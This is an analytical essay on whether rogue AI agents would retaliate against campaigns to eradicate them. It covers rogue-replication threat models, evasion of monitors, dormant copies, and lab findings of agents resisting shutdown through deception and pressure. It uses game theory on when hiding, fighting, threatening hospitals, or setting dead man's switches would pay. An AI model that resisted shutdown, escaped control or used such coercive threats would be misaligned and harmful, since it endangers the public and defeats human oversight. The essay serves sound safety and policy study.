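# Would rogue AI agents retaliate against a campaign to eradicate them?

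## Eradication campaigns against rogue AI and the forms retaliation could take

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions such as running commands, logging in to accounts, sending messages and paying for services. A rogue AI is an AI agent, or a group of copies of one, that neither its developer nor anyone else controls. An eradication campaign is a sustained effort to find and remove every running copy of a rogue AI and the means to restart it. Campaigns consist of takedowns, which are single operations such as seizing servers or revoking the credentials that the copies use. Retaliation is harm that a rogue AI does to infrastructure or people because of a takedown, or threatens in order to prevent one.

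Anyone deciding whether to approve an eradication campaign will want to know whether the rogue AI would retaliate, and how severely. No one has yet had to run such a campaign against a population of rogue AIs loose on the internet, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from takedowns of criminal software, from armed groups that lost their leaders, from desperate governments, and from tests and a few incidents involving AI agents.

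### How a rogue population could keep running

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published a threat model called "rogue replication" in 2024. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same name for the case where an agent, or a small set of agents, gains the ability to copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown. The resulting population keeps running without authorisation after the task it was deployed for has ended. A developer can switch off a model on its own machines, but an escaped population is hard to stop, largely because no one has authority over every machine it might run on.

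In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described one way an agent could escape shutdown. The agent contacts a company that rents out processors and finds a way to run there. Either the agent pays the bill, or somebody else pays without knowing what is running, and the developer can no longer unplug the agent. From there the agent can spread by breaking into more hardware or getting hold of money.

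Lawmakers have so far concentrated on shutting down models that AI companies control, which is easier than eradicating rogue copies. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress proposed in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order AI companies to shut down models that endanger life or the economy, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. Such an order would not stop a copy running on a server that the company doesn't know about.

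*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes persistence as a race. An agent that has reached what the paper terms the replication-persistent level treats every machine as disposable: it can rent a new one, move its keys, policies and memory across, and carry on without human help. The population persists when

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start and λ_takedown is the rate at which defenders remove them.

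The inequality also explains why a campaign has to aim at every copy. If a population doubles each week when nobody interferes, a takedown that removes 95 per cent of the copies sets it back by only a little over four weeks, because the remaining 5 per cent need log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 doublings to recover. Real populations would eventually run short of money and machines and stop doubling, but the surviving copies could still rebuild the population. At the paper's highest level, the agents also fund themselves and rewrite their own code as conditions change, which would lower the takedown rate while defenders were learning to raise it.

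### How far actual systems have got

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported that models had persisted despite shutdown attempts only in certain laboratory settings. Models could not reliably pass the identity checks required of new cloud computing customers, and agents lost track of long tasks. Part of this assessment is now out of date. The report stated that the length of tasks agents can manage had doubled every seven months on average since 2019. In November 2026, METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

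The most direct evidence on shutdown comes from METR's study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses the term "rogue deployment" for a group of agents that operates without any person knowing about it or having approved it. METR thought it plausible that agents at the four companies could have launched a very small one and had a reason to do so. The agents could not have hidden a sizeable one from an active company investigation, or kept it running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

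This finding concerns agents on a company's own systems, where the company can shut them down. It is weak evidence about copies on hijacked machines in several countries, and it is nine months old. METR also found the agents markedly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling adversaries than at engineering. Coercion depends on those weaker skills, because making a threat requires predicting how the target will react.

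Events since then suggest that AI agents are becoming more capable, though there has been no full escape. In May *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reported self-replication in tests and warned that a population spreading in this way would have "no single off switch". In July OpenAI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

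Sceptics quoted by ABC News think this misreads the incidents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents did what their training had rewarded, inside test environments with very lax security. Misra may well be right, but the copies would still be just as hard to remove. His objection does matter for retaliation, though, since an agent that spreads because its task rewards spreading has no obvious reason to punish anyone.

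*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) reports that by October AI agents had broken into and out of systems, while full escape remained hypothetical but perhaps near. The "Rogue Replication Timeline", an alternative version of the scenario *AI 2027*, had self-replicating AIs proliferating from the middle of 2026, so that forecast was running late. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, suggests that the main barriers to models gaining independence may lie in their capabilities more than in their motivations. If so, the delay offers little reassurance, because capabilities can improve.

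### From detection to relaxing containment

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the sequence that computer-security teams already use: detection, verification, response and recovery. Response consists of containment followed by neutralisation. The paper covers catastrophes, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but the same sequence makes sense for smaller incidents.

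Detection means noticing that something is running that should not be. Verification means confirming what it is, since a human criminal using AI tools may leave similar traces. Every later step depends on both. Gruetzemacher calls them crucial but leaves them out of scope. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what the agents can do. In an exercise in METR's study, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost at once.

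Containment stops the incident from growing by cutting off the data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power that the AI depends on. It ranges from isolating one facility to shutting down power grids, which is the top step of Gruetzemacher's escalation ladder. Containment can succeed even if copies survive, as long as they can no longer operate freely. Its weakness is that it assumes the authorities can reach the machines involved, and a population that has spread to consumer devices may be largely out of their reach.

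Neutralisation removes the contained copies and whatever could bring them back. Containment should continue until this is done, because lifting it earlier "resets the clock", as Gruetzemacher puts it. To illustrate the risk from dormant copies, Gruetzemacher imagines an agent that has stored its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in pieces across many household devices, along with a simple program that monitors the news. When the news shows that the emergency is over, the program restarts the agent, which now knows how the last attempt failed.

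This makes it hardest to judge when a campaign is over. A network with no copies left looks the same as one where the remaining copies are waiting. Containment also hurts the public for as long as it lasts, so the pressure to declare victory grows daily. Gruetzemacher writes that leaving the containment measures in place indefinitely would be a sure remedy, and that replacing the affected hardware would give nearly complete confidence, but doubts that anyone would go that far short of a near-existential disaster.

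The difficulty of an eradication campaign depends on how capable the adversary is and how deeply it has embedded itself. Gruetzemacher's framework separates these two factors, and the distinction matters for retaliation. A swarm of modest agents spread across thousands of devices may be very hard to remove but have little ability to retaliate. A highly capable system that has only just escaped might do serious damage, but it still runs on a few identifiable machines, which defenders can reach if they move quickly.

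### Four different acts

Discussions of "AI fighting back" conflate several kinds of behaviour that call for different responses. A rogue AI might, for example, run as three hundred copies on rented and hijacked servers, some of which can access the patient records of six hospitals.

Resisting shutdown means anything an agent does only to keep running, such as hiding, copying itself, or lying to investigators. For example, when a hosting company closes an account, the copy there might move to another provider before the deletion goes through, without disrupting hospitals.

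A deterrent threat is a threat of harm meant to stop the other side from acting. For example, copies of a rogue agent might warn a hosting company that hospitals will lose their records if it closes one more account. If the threat works, no harm follows. The other side has to know about the threat, so an attack prepared in secret has no deterrent effect, though it may still be dangerous.

A reprisal is harm done after a takedown has begun, whether to carry out a threat, to discourage further action, or for its own sake. For example, a company might close forty accounts used by copies of a rogue AI, and within an hour the copies might lock the records of one of six hospitals whose systems they can reach. They would spare the other five because they expect to survive the closures and want to keep something to bargain with.

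A last-resort attack comes from a side that expects to be destroyed and sees no better option. For example, if only twelve copies of an agent remain and every provider has blocked them, they might wipe the records of six hospitals. An agent that foresees the campaign could also strike before it starts. Gruetzemacher touches on this, remarking that systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks.

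A reprisal for its own sake and a last-resort attack can look identical from outside. They differ in whether the agent expects to survive, which investigators cannot observe directly. The difference matters because calling off the takedown might end a reprisal, but it will not end a last-resort attack unless the agent also comes to believe that it has a future.

Some damage fits none of these categories. If fleeing copies overload a hospital server and it crashes, patients suffer, but the outage served no purpose for the copies, and better protection for the server would have prevented it. Harm caused by the campaign itself, such as a blackout the authorities impose to cut off a rogue AI's power, also falls outside them. A planner who counts that harm as retaliation will draw the wrong lesson for the next campaign.

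Laboratory evidence bears mostly on the mildest of the four. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in which agents tried to avoid shutdown, used deception or pressure to stay in operation, and in a handful of cases attempted to copy themselves to another machine. Pressure is already a step towards threats, but the paper found no confirmed incidents of this kind outside controlled research, and it warns against reading the results as a human-like desire to stay alive. To retaliate, an agent must also be able to hurt somebody, have a reason to do it, and do it because of the takedown, so evidence that models resist shutdown does not establish that they will retaliate.

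### Deterrence in both directions

Strategists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment discourages an opponent from doing something it could do by making it expect to suffer afterwards. Deterrence by denial works by convincing the opponent that the attempt will fail, or will succeed only with unacceptable losses.

A rogue AI could try to deter an eradication campaign through punishment, such as the threat against the hospitals, or through denial, such as scattering copies so widely that a campaign looks hopeless. Denial requires no threat to anyone. Defenders can use it too, since threatening a hospital gives the AI little leverage if the hospital can restore its records from offline backups within hours. Punishment suits defenders much less well, because an eradication campaign already commits them to the worst they can do to the agent and leaves them little else to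 threaten.

Gruetzemacher argues that resilience, which the paper defines as hardening infrastructure and preparing society for shutdowns, would itself deter an AI system from trying to seize control, because the system would be less certain that it could succeed. Deterrence also depends on the system having reason to believe that humans would carry out a threatened shutdown. Leaders who know that cutting the power would kill large numbers of their own citizens may never give the order, and a capable adversary can work that out. Food reserves and backup power make the threat more credible by reducing the harm a shutdown would cause.

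### What existing plans leave out

Most published work on stopping a rogue AI treats it as an engineering problem. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American research institute RAND, assumes a globally distributed rogue AI that poses an imminent and catastrophic danger. It assesses three technical options with worldwide reach that the United States could conceivably use alone and at short notice: detonating nuclear weapons in space to create electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the internet, and using specialised AI tools to hunt the rogue AI. Vermeer deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and methods to "deter, coerce, or persuade" a rogue AI, while calling these alternatives "likely critical elements" of an overall strategy. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely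 to be reliable or effective, which makes the omission of these alternatives more important.

Other work fills little of the gap. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Because the exercise takes the attack as its premise, it is a poor guide to whether a takedown would have provoked one. An online essay, *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, does discuss strategies outside engineering, including kill switches as a form of democratic leverage. Gruetzemacher's discussion of deterrence is three paragraphs long and concerns AI systems that are considering a bid for power, which have much more to lose than a system already evading eradication.

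## Working out whether a hunted agent gains more by hiding or by fighting

A hunted agent can carry on as before, hide, or attack the people hunting it. Decision theory can help predict which it will choose, provided its goals are stable enough for it to compare outcomes. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) calculated when an AI that humans might shut down would do better by fighting them. Saklakov was considering an AI that is still under human control and might try to seize power. A rogue AI has already left that control, but its choice has the same structure, and the risk of shutdown comes from the eradication campaign.

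### Saklakov's model

Time passes in steps, which could be hours or weeks. The agent earns a reward r for every step it keeps running. It values later rewards less, multiplying a reward one step away by a discount factor γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.99 the agent is patient, since a reward loses half its value only when it is about 69 steps away, compared with fewer than seven steps when γ = 0.9.

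In each step humans shut the agent down with probability p, and from then on it earns nothing. Its chance of still running after t steps is (1−p)^t, so an agent that never fights can expect

$$V_{\text{wait}} = r + \gamma(1-p)r + \gamma^2(1-p)^2r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

Or it can fight at once. Fighting has a one-time cost C, which covers the resources spent and any damage suffered, and it uses up the current step. After that nobody can shut the agent down, so it collects r for ever:

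$$V_{\text{fight}} = -C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}$$

Fighting pays as long as C stays below the level that makes the two values equal. With r = 1, that level is

$$C^* = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

For a patient agent with γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown per step, C* is 48.75, so it would give up nearly 49 steps' worth of reward to remove that risk. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the threshold drops to 3.74. An agent with γ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of shutdown per step would not fight even if fighting took nothing but the step itself, because that step would be worth more to it than the future reward it would gain.

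Saklakov concludes from results like these that a capable, misaligned AI with long-term goals will fight by default. Saklakov then models people's choice as a game in which they either trust the AI or strike first. If the AI loses nothing by fighting, people who know this will strike first, and no stable peace is possible.

This conclusion comes mostly from assuming that fighting always succeeds, that the chance of shutdown stays the same whatever the agent does, and that the agent cannot hide. Saklakov does count evading oversight as a form of confrontation, so an escape that made the agent permanently safe would be a victory, but the model doesn't let an agent partly reduce its risk by keeping quiet. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) makes a related criticism, that models of this kind overlook an AI that gradually becomes less dependent on infrastructure humans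 control. That paper is about moving industry into space, which doesn't help an agent running on rented servers, but the criticism applies on Earth too.

The game also doesn't settle whether an AI would fight back against an eradication campaign. Such a campaign is a first strike by humans, and in that case Saklakov gives the AI a payoff of zero if it submits but describes its payoff for fighting only as "low". In the game, the AI would fight back only if "low" means more than zero.

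### Letting the fight fail and the agent hide

The next example drops these assumptions one at a time. Its numbers are not Saklakov's and don't describe any real agent. It sets r = 1, γ = 0.9 and C = 1. Fighting succeeds with probability q, and an agent that fails gets nothing afterwards, so fighting is worth −1 + 9q. The table shows the value of not fighting at various levels of risk, and the probability of success above which fighting is worth more.

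| Chance of shutdown per step (p) | Value of not fighting | Fighting pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.5 | never pays |
| 10% | 5.3 | 70% |
| 25% | 3.1 | 45% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 31% |
| 100% | 1.0 | 22% |

An agent with an even chance of winning would hide if its risk of shutdown were 10 per cent and fight if it were 25 per cent. If shutdown were certain in the next step, it would fight with only about a 22 per cent chance of winning.

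Suppose the agent can also hide, and that hiding cuts its risk from 10 per cent to 2 per cent per step. Hiding is then worth about 8.5 and certain victory only 8, so the agent should hide even if it were sure to win the fight. An agent in no danger would expect 10. Fighting reduces that by 2 (one for C and one for the step spent fighting), while a 2 per cent risk reduces it by only about 1.5.

Hiding has drawbacks too. An online essay, *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, points out that an escaped AI cannot easily hide while improving itself and gathering money, allies and computing power, because large training runs attract attention. If hiding halves the reward, it is worth about 4.2, less than the 5.3 the agent gets by carrying on in the open at a 10 per cent risk. The agent would then hide only if the risk in the open exceeded about 15 per cent. Once hidden, it would still need a 58 per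 cent chance of winning before it came out to fight.

The value of fighting, −1 + 9q, does not depend on p, so a campaign that closes in on an agent gives it more reason to fight only by removing what it could have had by not fighting. This is why, as Saklakov remarks in passing, an AI expecting an imminent attack has more reason to fight, since the attack effectively raises p.

Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view without algebra in an essay series on how to solve the alignment problem. He argues that whether going rogue is rational for an AI depends on its chance of success, how bad failure would be, and how good its best alternative is. He thinks the classic arguments often left out this comparison because they assumed an AI powerful enough to take over the world easily. A few hundred copies on hijacked servers are far less powerful than that.

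An agent that is certain to be removed would not necessarily attack. Many hunted agents would have less than a one-in-five chance of defeating a campaign, and on these numbers they would do nothing. Even cornered animals may not always attack. *The ecology of human fear*, a review of research on defensive behaviour, reports that animals tend to attack explosively when a threat is very close, but tend to become immobile when they cannot control or escape the situation. AI agents did not evolve these reflexes, so the review can't tell us what they would do, but it is a good reason to distrust the popular comparison with a cornered animal.

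### Copies that carry on the goal

Saklakov's agent is alone, and shutdown ends everything it cares about. For one copy among three hundred that may be false.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on who should be liable for what AI agents do, illustrates the difference with a pair of twins. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's misdeeds will not restrain Betty. But if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything Betty did so that Betty can carry on. Punishment then works only if it reaches both twins. Copies that share a goal resemble the second pair, and the others lose very little when one is removed.

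Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, found that whether a model approves its own shutdown depends on what it takes itself to be. They trained five openly available models on short dialogues that stated what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process, the model family, its goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes or intentions. Hao and Ho then asked the models whether they would approve a plan to shut them down and hand their work to an identical copy. Models without this training approved 47 per cent of the time. Approval rose to 95 per cent among models trained to identify with their goal, and to between 74 and 84 per cent among those trained to identify with their weights, family or preferences. It fell to 11 per cent among models trained to identify with the running process.

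These were multiple-choice answers to imaginary situations, and no model had any tools or anything at stake, so the percentages should not be applied to real agents. The direction of the results still suggests that the same shutdown can matter little to one agent and be the end of everything to another, even if both have the same abilities. Hao and Ho also found that the models that could see themselves in a copy were about three times as likely as the untrained ones to approve making more copies of themselves, which would make them harder to eradicate.

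A copy that is about to be removed has less reason to attack if other copies survive to pursue the same goal. Suppose that a takedown is certain to remove it in the next step, while the other copies face a 10 per cent risk per step. If it cares only about the shared goal, their future is still worth 5.3 to it. An attack that only intensifies the search raises their risk to 30 per cent and cuts that value to 2.7. An attack that intimidates the campaign halves their risk and raises the value to 6.9. Even if attacking has no other downside, it is worthwhile only when the chance of intimidation is above about 61 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the lone agent in the same position.

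A copy that does not mind being removed can also attack on behalf of the others without worrying about its own survival. So although shared goals make pointless attacks less likely, they make it easier to launch an attack that would help the rest of the population.

How much the survivors are worth depends on whether they can rebuild. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, modelled a population whose members work together to gain access to new computers. During each round of attempts the population N changes at a rate proportional to

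$$N\,[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu]$$

Here p(N) is the chance that the joint attempt succeeds (a different p from Saklakov's), κ is the number of new agents that each member adds after a success, and μ is the share of agents lost to detection, expired access or exhausted budgets. Larger groups succeed more often. If each success adds one agent for every two in the population and a tenth of the agents disappear per round, the population grows only when more than one attempt in five succeeds. A group too small to succeed that often will shrink, even though each member is as capable as before.

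This qualifies the earlier calculation, in which the surviving 5 per cent of a population recovered in a little over four doublings. If the agents depend on cooperation, 5 per cent may be below the threshold for recovering at all. The population would then be doomed before the last copy disappeared, and copies able to work this out would be cornered sooner than one would expect from the number still running. Crawley and Tanaka offer their model as a toy for organising thought. It does not cover dormant copies, which could wait without dwindling, and the threshold does not exist if each agent can spread by itself.

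Some agents have goals that end when they do, like Hao and Ho's models that identified with the running process. Such an agent gains nothing if other copies survive, so a copy targeted for takedown has little to lose by fighting. However, goals of this kind often end soon, which also leaves the agent little to gain by fighting. Carlsmith gives the example of a coding task due in ten minutes, which leaves no time to benefit from breaking into extra computers. The agents with the most reason to fight for their own survival would have a long-term goal and believe that no other copy could pursue it for them.

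### What an attack reveals and what it breaks

An attack reveals to defenders that an agent exists, and often where it is. If an attack raised the hidden agent's risk from 2 to 50 per cent, the value of its future would fall from 8.5 to 1.8. The attack would have to bring in more than 6.7 steps' worth of reward to make up for that, and few attacks on a hospital would gain a software agent that much.

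The calculation changes when the agent is about to lose the means of attack anyway. In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) studied when to use a secret way into an opponent's computers. They described such a resource by its stealth, the chance that it will still work next time if its owner uses it now, and its persistence, the chance that it will still work next time if the owner holds it back. Because the stakes vary over time, the owner wants to save it for an important occasion, but not wait so long that the target closes the hole.

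In Axelrod and Iliev's basic example, the roll of a die sets the stakes in each period, using the resource halves its chance of surviving, and the owner discounts the future by a tenth per period. If an unused resource is sure to last, the owner should wait for a roll of four or more, but if it has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting, the owner should use it at once, even on a roll of one. Axelrod and Iliev apply this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. Stuxnet relied on four software flaws that nobody had yet patched. Its makers could not expect the flaws to stay open for long, so the model predicts early use, which is apparently what happened.

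A rogue AI with access to six hospitals holds a resource of this kind. Using the access while it looks secure wastes it. But if the AI's copies learn that the hospitals will change every password tonight, they will lose the access even if they don't use it. Defensive work that doesn't affect any copy can therefore create pressure to "use it or lose it". Still, damaging a hospital's records is only useful to an agent if it gets the agent something it needs, and Axelrod and Iliev simply assume that using the resource brings a gain.

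Some attacks would also hurt the attacker. Saklakov's agent keeps earning the full reward forever if it wins, but an agent that brought down a power grid would bring down servers it runs on. If victory leaves it with half its former reward, fighting is worth −1 + 4.5q, where q is the chance of winning. At a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, that is worth less than waiting even if victory is certain. If shutdown is certain in the next step, the agent needs a 44 per cent chance of winning to justify fighting, double what it needs when victory brings the full reward.

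This protects some targets far better than others. The agent needs electricity, data centres and telephone networks to keep running, so it has a reason to leave them alone for as long as it hopes to survive. It has no such reason to spare a hospital, a water company or a bank that does not handle its payments. The protection would shrink if agents gained their own power and hardware.

### Campaigns that leave the quiet copies

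In practice, a campaign changes the population it targets, though the analysis so far has treated the agents as fixed. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) warns that a safeguard can reduce the number of agents while changing which ones survive and reproduce, much as antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant strains to cause later infections.

The surviving population can quickly become mostly quiet copies. If a takedown catches 90 per cent of 50 conspicuous copies and 20 per cent of 50 quiet ones, 45 copies remain, 40 of them quiet. A second round with the same catch rates leaves about 33, nearly all of them quiet. The first round removes 55 per cent of the copies, the second removes about 28 per cent of the remaining copies, and a third would remove about 21 per cent of those still left.

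Selection works only if the copies differ in ways they pass on. If the copies were identical, those that survived a takedown by luck would be just as easy to find as the ones removed. Agents that write notes and revise their own instructions do differ, and their copies can inherit the changes. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) adds that doses of antibiotic too weak to stop ordinary bacteria still favour resistant ones, which suggests that a weak campaign could do more harm than good. It also notes that AI agents, unlike bacteria, can reason ahead, so a copy that notices others disappearing can go quiet without waiting for selection. For that reason, the paper suggests a second analogy with insurgents, who survive by staying hidden in a larger population.

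Hunting does not always favour the timid, though. Leclerc, Zedrosser and colleagues (2019), in *Hunters select for behavioral traits in a large carnivore*, tracked brown bears in Sweden, where most hunters used dogs. Bears that lived longer kept farther from roads, but the males that survived were more active during hunting hours than those that hunters killed that season. At nine in the morning, the surviving males moved at about 81 metres an hour, against 42 for those killed. A bear already on the move probably gets away from the dogs sooner. Leclerc and colleagues cite fisheries research predicting that passive gear catches bold animals, while active pursuit catches shy ones. They could not tell whether the bears inherit these habits.

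By analogy, a campaign that waits for suspicious traffic or unpaid bills will mostly catch active copies. Searching machine by machine would catch inactive copies and favour those that move as soon as the search comes near. No one has tested this on AI agents, but it is plausible that the search method determines which kind of copy survives.

Attacks are conspicuous, so a campaign that finds rogue copies by waiting for them to cause trouble will tend to remove the aggressive ones early. The copies that remain will be quieter, but they won't necessarily retaliate less. A copy may be quiet because it has no interest in attacking or because it is saving its access to a hospital's systems for later, and the two look the same from outside. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, points out that a capable agent doesn't need to be invisible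 if it looks normal. A campaign that has met no resistance for a month has therefore learned little about the copies it hasn't found.

### Stopping a takedown and punishing one

In every version of the model above, fighting is worthwhile because it reduces the risk of shutdown. An attack that leaves the takedown running doesn't have this benefit. For the agent that faces certain removal in the next step, doing nothing is worth 1, the reward for its remaining step. An attack that changes nothing is worth −1, because the agent incurs C, loses that reward and is removed anyway.

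An attack that only buys time is a limited success. If locking a hospital's records distracts the responders for three steps, the agent gains 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73, or about 2.4. Subtracting C leaves 1.4, which is better than doing nothing. A delay of two steps would not be long enough to make the attack better than doing nothing.

So the model can explain why copies might lock one hospital's records and offer to unlock them if the hosting company stops closing accounts, but not why the last twelve copies, blocked everywhere, would wipe the records of all six hospitals. By then the damage would stop nothing, and there would be nobody left to bargain for. Saklakov's thresholds, however high, are therefore no evidence for such attacks. A side that has already lost may have other reasons to punish, such as an earlier commitment to do so, but the model does not include them.

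If wiping the hospitals' records takes one command and uses no resources or time, then C is close to zero and a doomed agent is no better or worse off whether it wipes them or not. Even a weak motive, such as a fragment of an old instruction or a habit from training, could then determine whether it does, unless the agent still has something to lose.

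## Judging whether a threat of retaliation is credible

Suppose copies of a rogue AI tell a hosting company that they will wipe six hospitals' patient records if it closes one more account, and the company closes it anyway. Wiping the records will not reopen the account, and the attack may lead investigators to the remaining copies. A company that foresees this has some reason to ignore the threat.

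The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of such threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He defined a threat as a statement that someone will do a thing they would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. If they would want to do it anyway, he called the statement a warning. If copies of a rogue AI could delay a takedown by locking a hospital's records, announcing that they will do so is a warning, and the people hunting them should take it seriously. A threat of pure punishment is credible only if the other side has some other reason to believe the copies would carry it out.

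### Working the game backwards

Invented numbers can illustrate the difficulty. The hunters score 0 if they leave the rogue AI alone and 10 if they eradicate it without a reprisal. A reprisal lowers their score by 50, so eradication followed by a reprisal leaves them at −40. Like the cornered agent discussed earlier, the rogue AI scores 1 if it does nothing in its last step and −1 if it makes an attack that fails to stop the takedown.

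Game theorists solve this kind of game by working backward from the last move. The agent moves last, and by then it would get −1 from attacking and 1 from not attacking, so it does not attack. The hunters foresee this and go ahead, because that gets them 10 and holding off gets them 0. The agent can foresee their choice too, so it gains nothing by making the threat. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) gives the same analysis of any one-off threat between rational players who cannot commit themselves in advance.

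Real hunters can't be certain that the agent reasons this way. If they put the probability of a reprisal at x, going ahead is worth 10 − 50x to them, so the threat deters them only if x is above 20 per cent. Schelling derived a general version of this rule. If going ahead is worth 1 unpunished and −X punished, the threat deters when the probability of punishment exceeds 1/(1+X). Dividing the hunters' payoffs by 10 gives X = 4 and the same 20 per cent.

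The hunters may also be able to disarm whatever would carry out the reprisal. If they succeed 60 per cent of the time, a mechanism that is certain to fire when left alone will actually fire only 40 per cent of the time. To produce a 20 per cent risk, the chance that it would otherwise fire must then be above 50 per cent. In general, the hunters are deterred only if

$$f > \frac{V}{L\,(1-d)}$$

where f is the chance that the mechanism would fire if nobody disarmed it, V is the value of eradication, L is the loss from a reprisal, and d is the chance of disarming the mechanism in time.

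| Situation | V | L | d | Hunters are deterred if f exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 50 | 0 | 20% |
| Hunters can often disarm the mechanism | 10 | 50 | 60% | 50% |
| Hunters can usually disarm it | 10 | 50 | 80% | never deterred |
| Backups reduce the damage | 10 | 15 | 0 | 67% |
| The AI is more dangerous if left alone | 30 | 50 | 0 | 60% |

The last row creates a difficulty for the agent. To make its threat believable, it has to show that it can do serious harm, but showing this gives the hunters more reason to remove it.

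A very large threat can work even if the hunters think it is unlikely to be carried out. If a reprisal would cause a loss (L) of 5,000, a probability (f) of just over 0.2 per cent is enough to deter them. Schelling thought that a threat could be too large only if its size made it hard to believe. An agent that claims it can black out a continent is threatening an enormous L, but hunters who have seen no sign of such access should set f very low. They need to estimate what the agent can reach before they assess how determined it is.

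### Automatic reprisals

One way to get around the backward argument is to remove the last decision. Schelling compared this to a driver who speeds up until they can't stop. The other driver, seeing this, is the only one who can still prevent the collision.

*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, takes an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks past the London police unharmed because he carries a bomb and keeps his hand on the trigger. He explains that the bomb protects him only because the police believe he would use it.

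A dead man's switch would not depend on that belief. One copy of the rogue AI sends a regular signal, and a separate program wipes the hospitals' records if the signal stops, so nobody has to decide anything after the takedown. Software is well suited to this, so the idea is worth taking seriously whatever the record of real dead man's switches in criminal networks. The hunters' estimate of f then depends on whether the switch exists and works.

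Apart from disarming, the main problem with a dead man's switch is accidents. Schelling used the example of a watchdog, which may bite people who aren't trespassing. A switch that fires when a signal stops will also fire when a network fails or a hospital restarts its server. If the chance of an accident is 1 per cent each week, the chance of at least one in a year is about 41 per cent. After an accident, the copies would lose their bargaining position and probably face the campaign that they built the switch to prevent. A switch that waits longer before firing is less prone to accidents, but it gives the hunters more time to find it.

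The threat also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Schelling notes that police officers who write a car's number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver can no longer be swayed by the driver's threats. Similarly, a hosting company can't be swayed if its systems close fraudulent accounts automatically. Automatic closure protects the company only if the agent knows about it before setting the switch. If the switch is already running, the company closes the account, the records disappear, and both sides are worse off.

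### Building a reputation

An agent might carry out one otherwise pointless reprisal so that the hunters believe its next threat. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from a problem that the game theorist Reinhard Selten found with this idea. A chain store has branches in many towns, and in one town after another a rival decides whether to open a shop. The chain can fight a rival with price cuts that hurt both. In the last town it has no later rivals to deter, so it won't fight, and the last rival enters regardless of what happened before. Fighting in the second-last town therefore deters nobody either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights.

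Economists call this the chain-store paradox, because in practice people do seem to fight for a reputation. Kreps and Wilson showed that a little doubt is enough to explain it. Suppose the rivals think there is one chance in a thousand that the chain enjoys fighting. A chain that doesn't enjoy it will still fight early rivals, because giving way even once would reveal that it doesn't. The early rivals know this, so they stay out.

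In their model, hunters with n takedowns left would hold off if the chance that the AI truly wants revenge is above bⁿ, where b is the probability of reprisal at which a single takedown stops being worthwhile. In the worked game b is 0.2, so a one-in-a-thousand chance deters the hunters while five or more takedowns remain (0.2⁵ is about 0.0003). With four left, the threshold rises to 0.0016 and they go ahead. An AI with no taste for revenge would then retaliate about 12 per cent of the time to keep up the pretence, but it would not retaliate against the final takedown.

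This result is of limited help to a hunted AI. A campaign to remove every copy is heading for a last round, and one that strikes all the copies at once has only one round, so a reputation for fighting back would have no later use. Building a reputation also means accepting a loss now for a benefit later, and Kreps and Wilson found that a player who cares little about the future gives way at the first challenge. If the benefit of being left alone for a round is twice the loss from a fight, this happens when the player values the next round less than a third as much as the present one.

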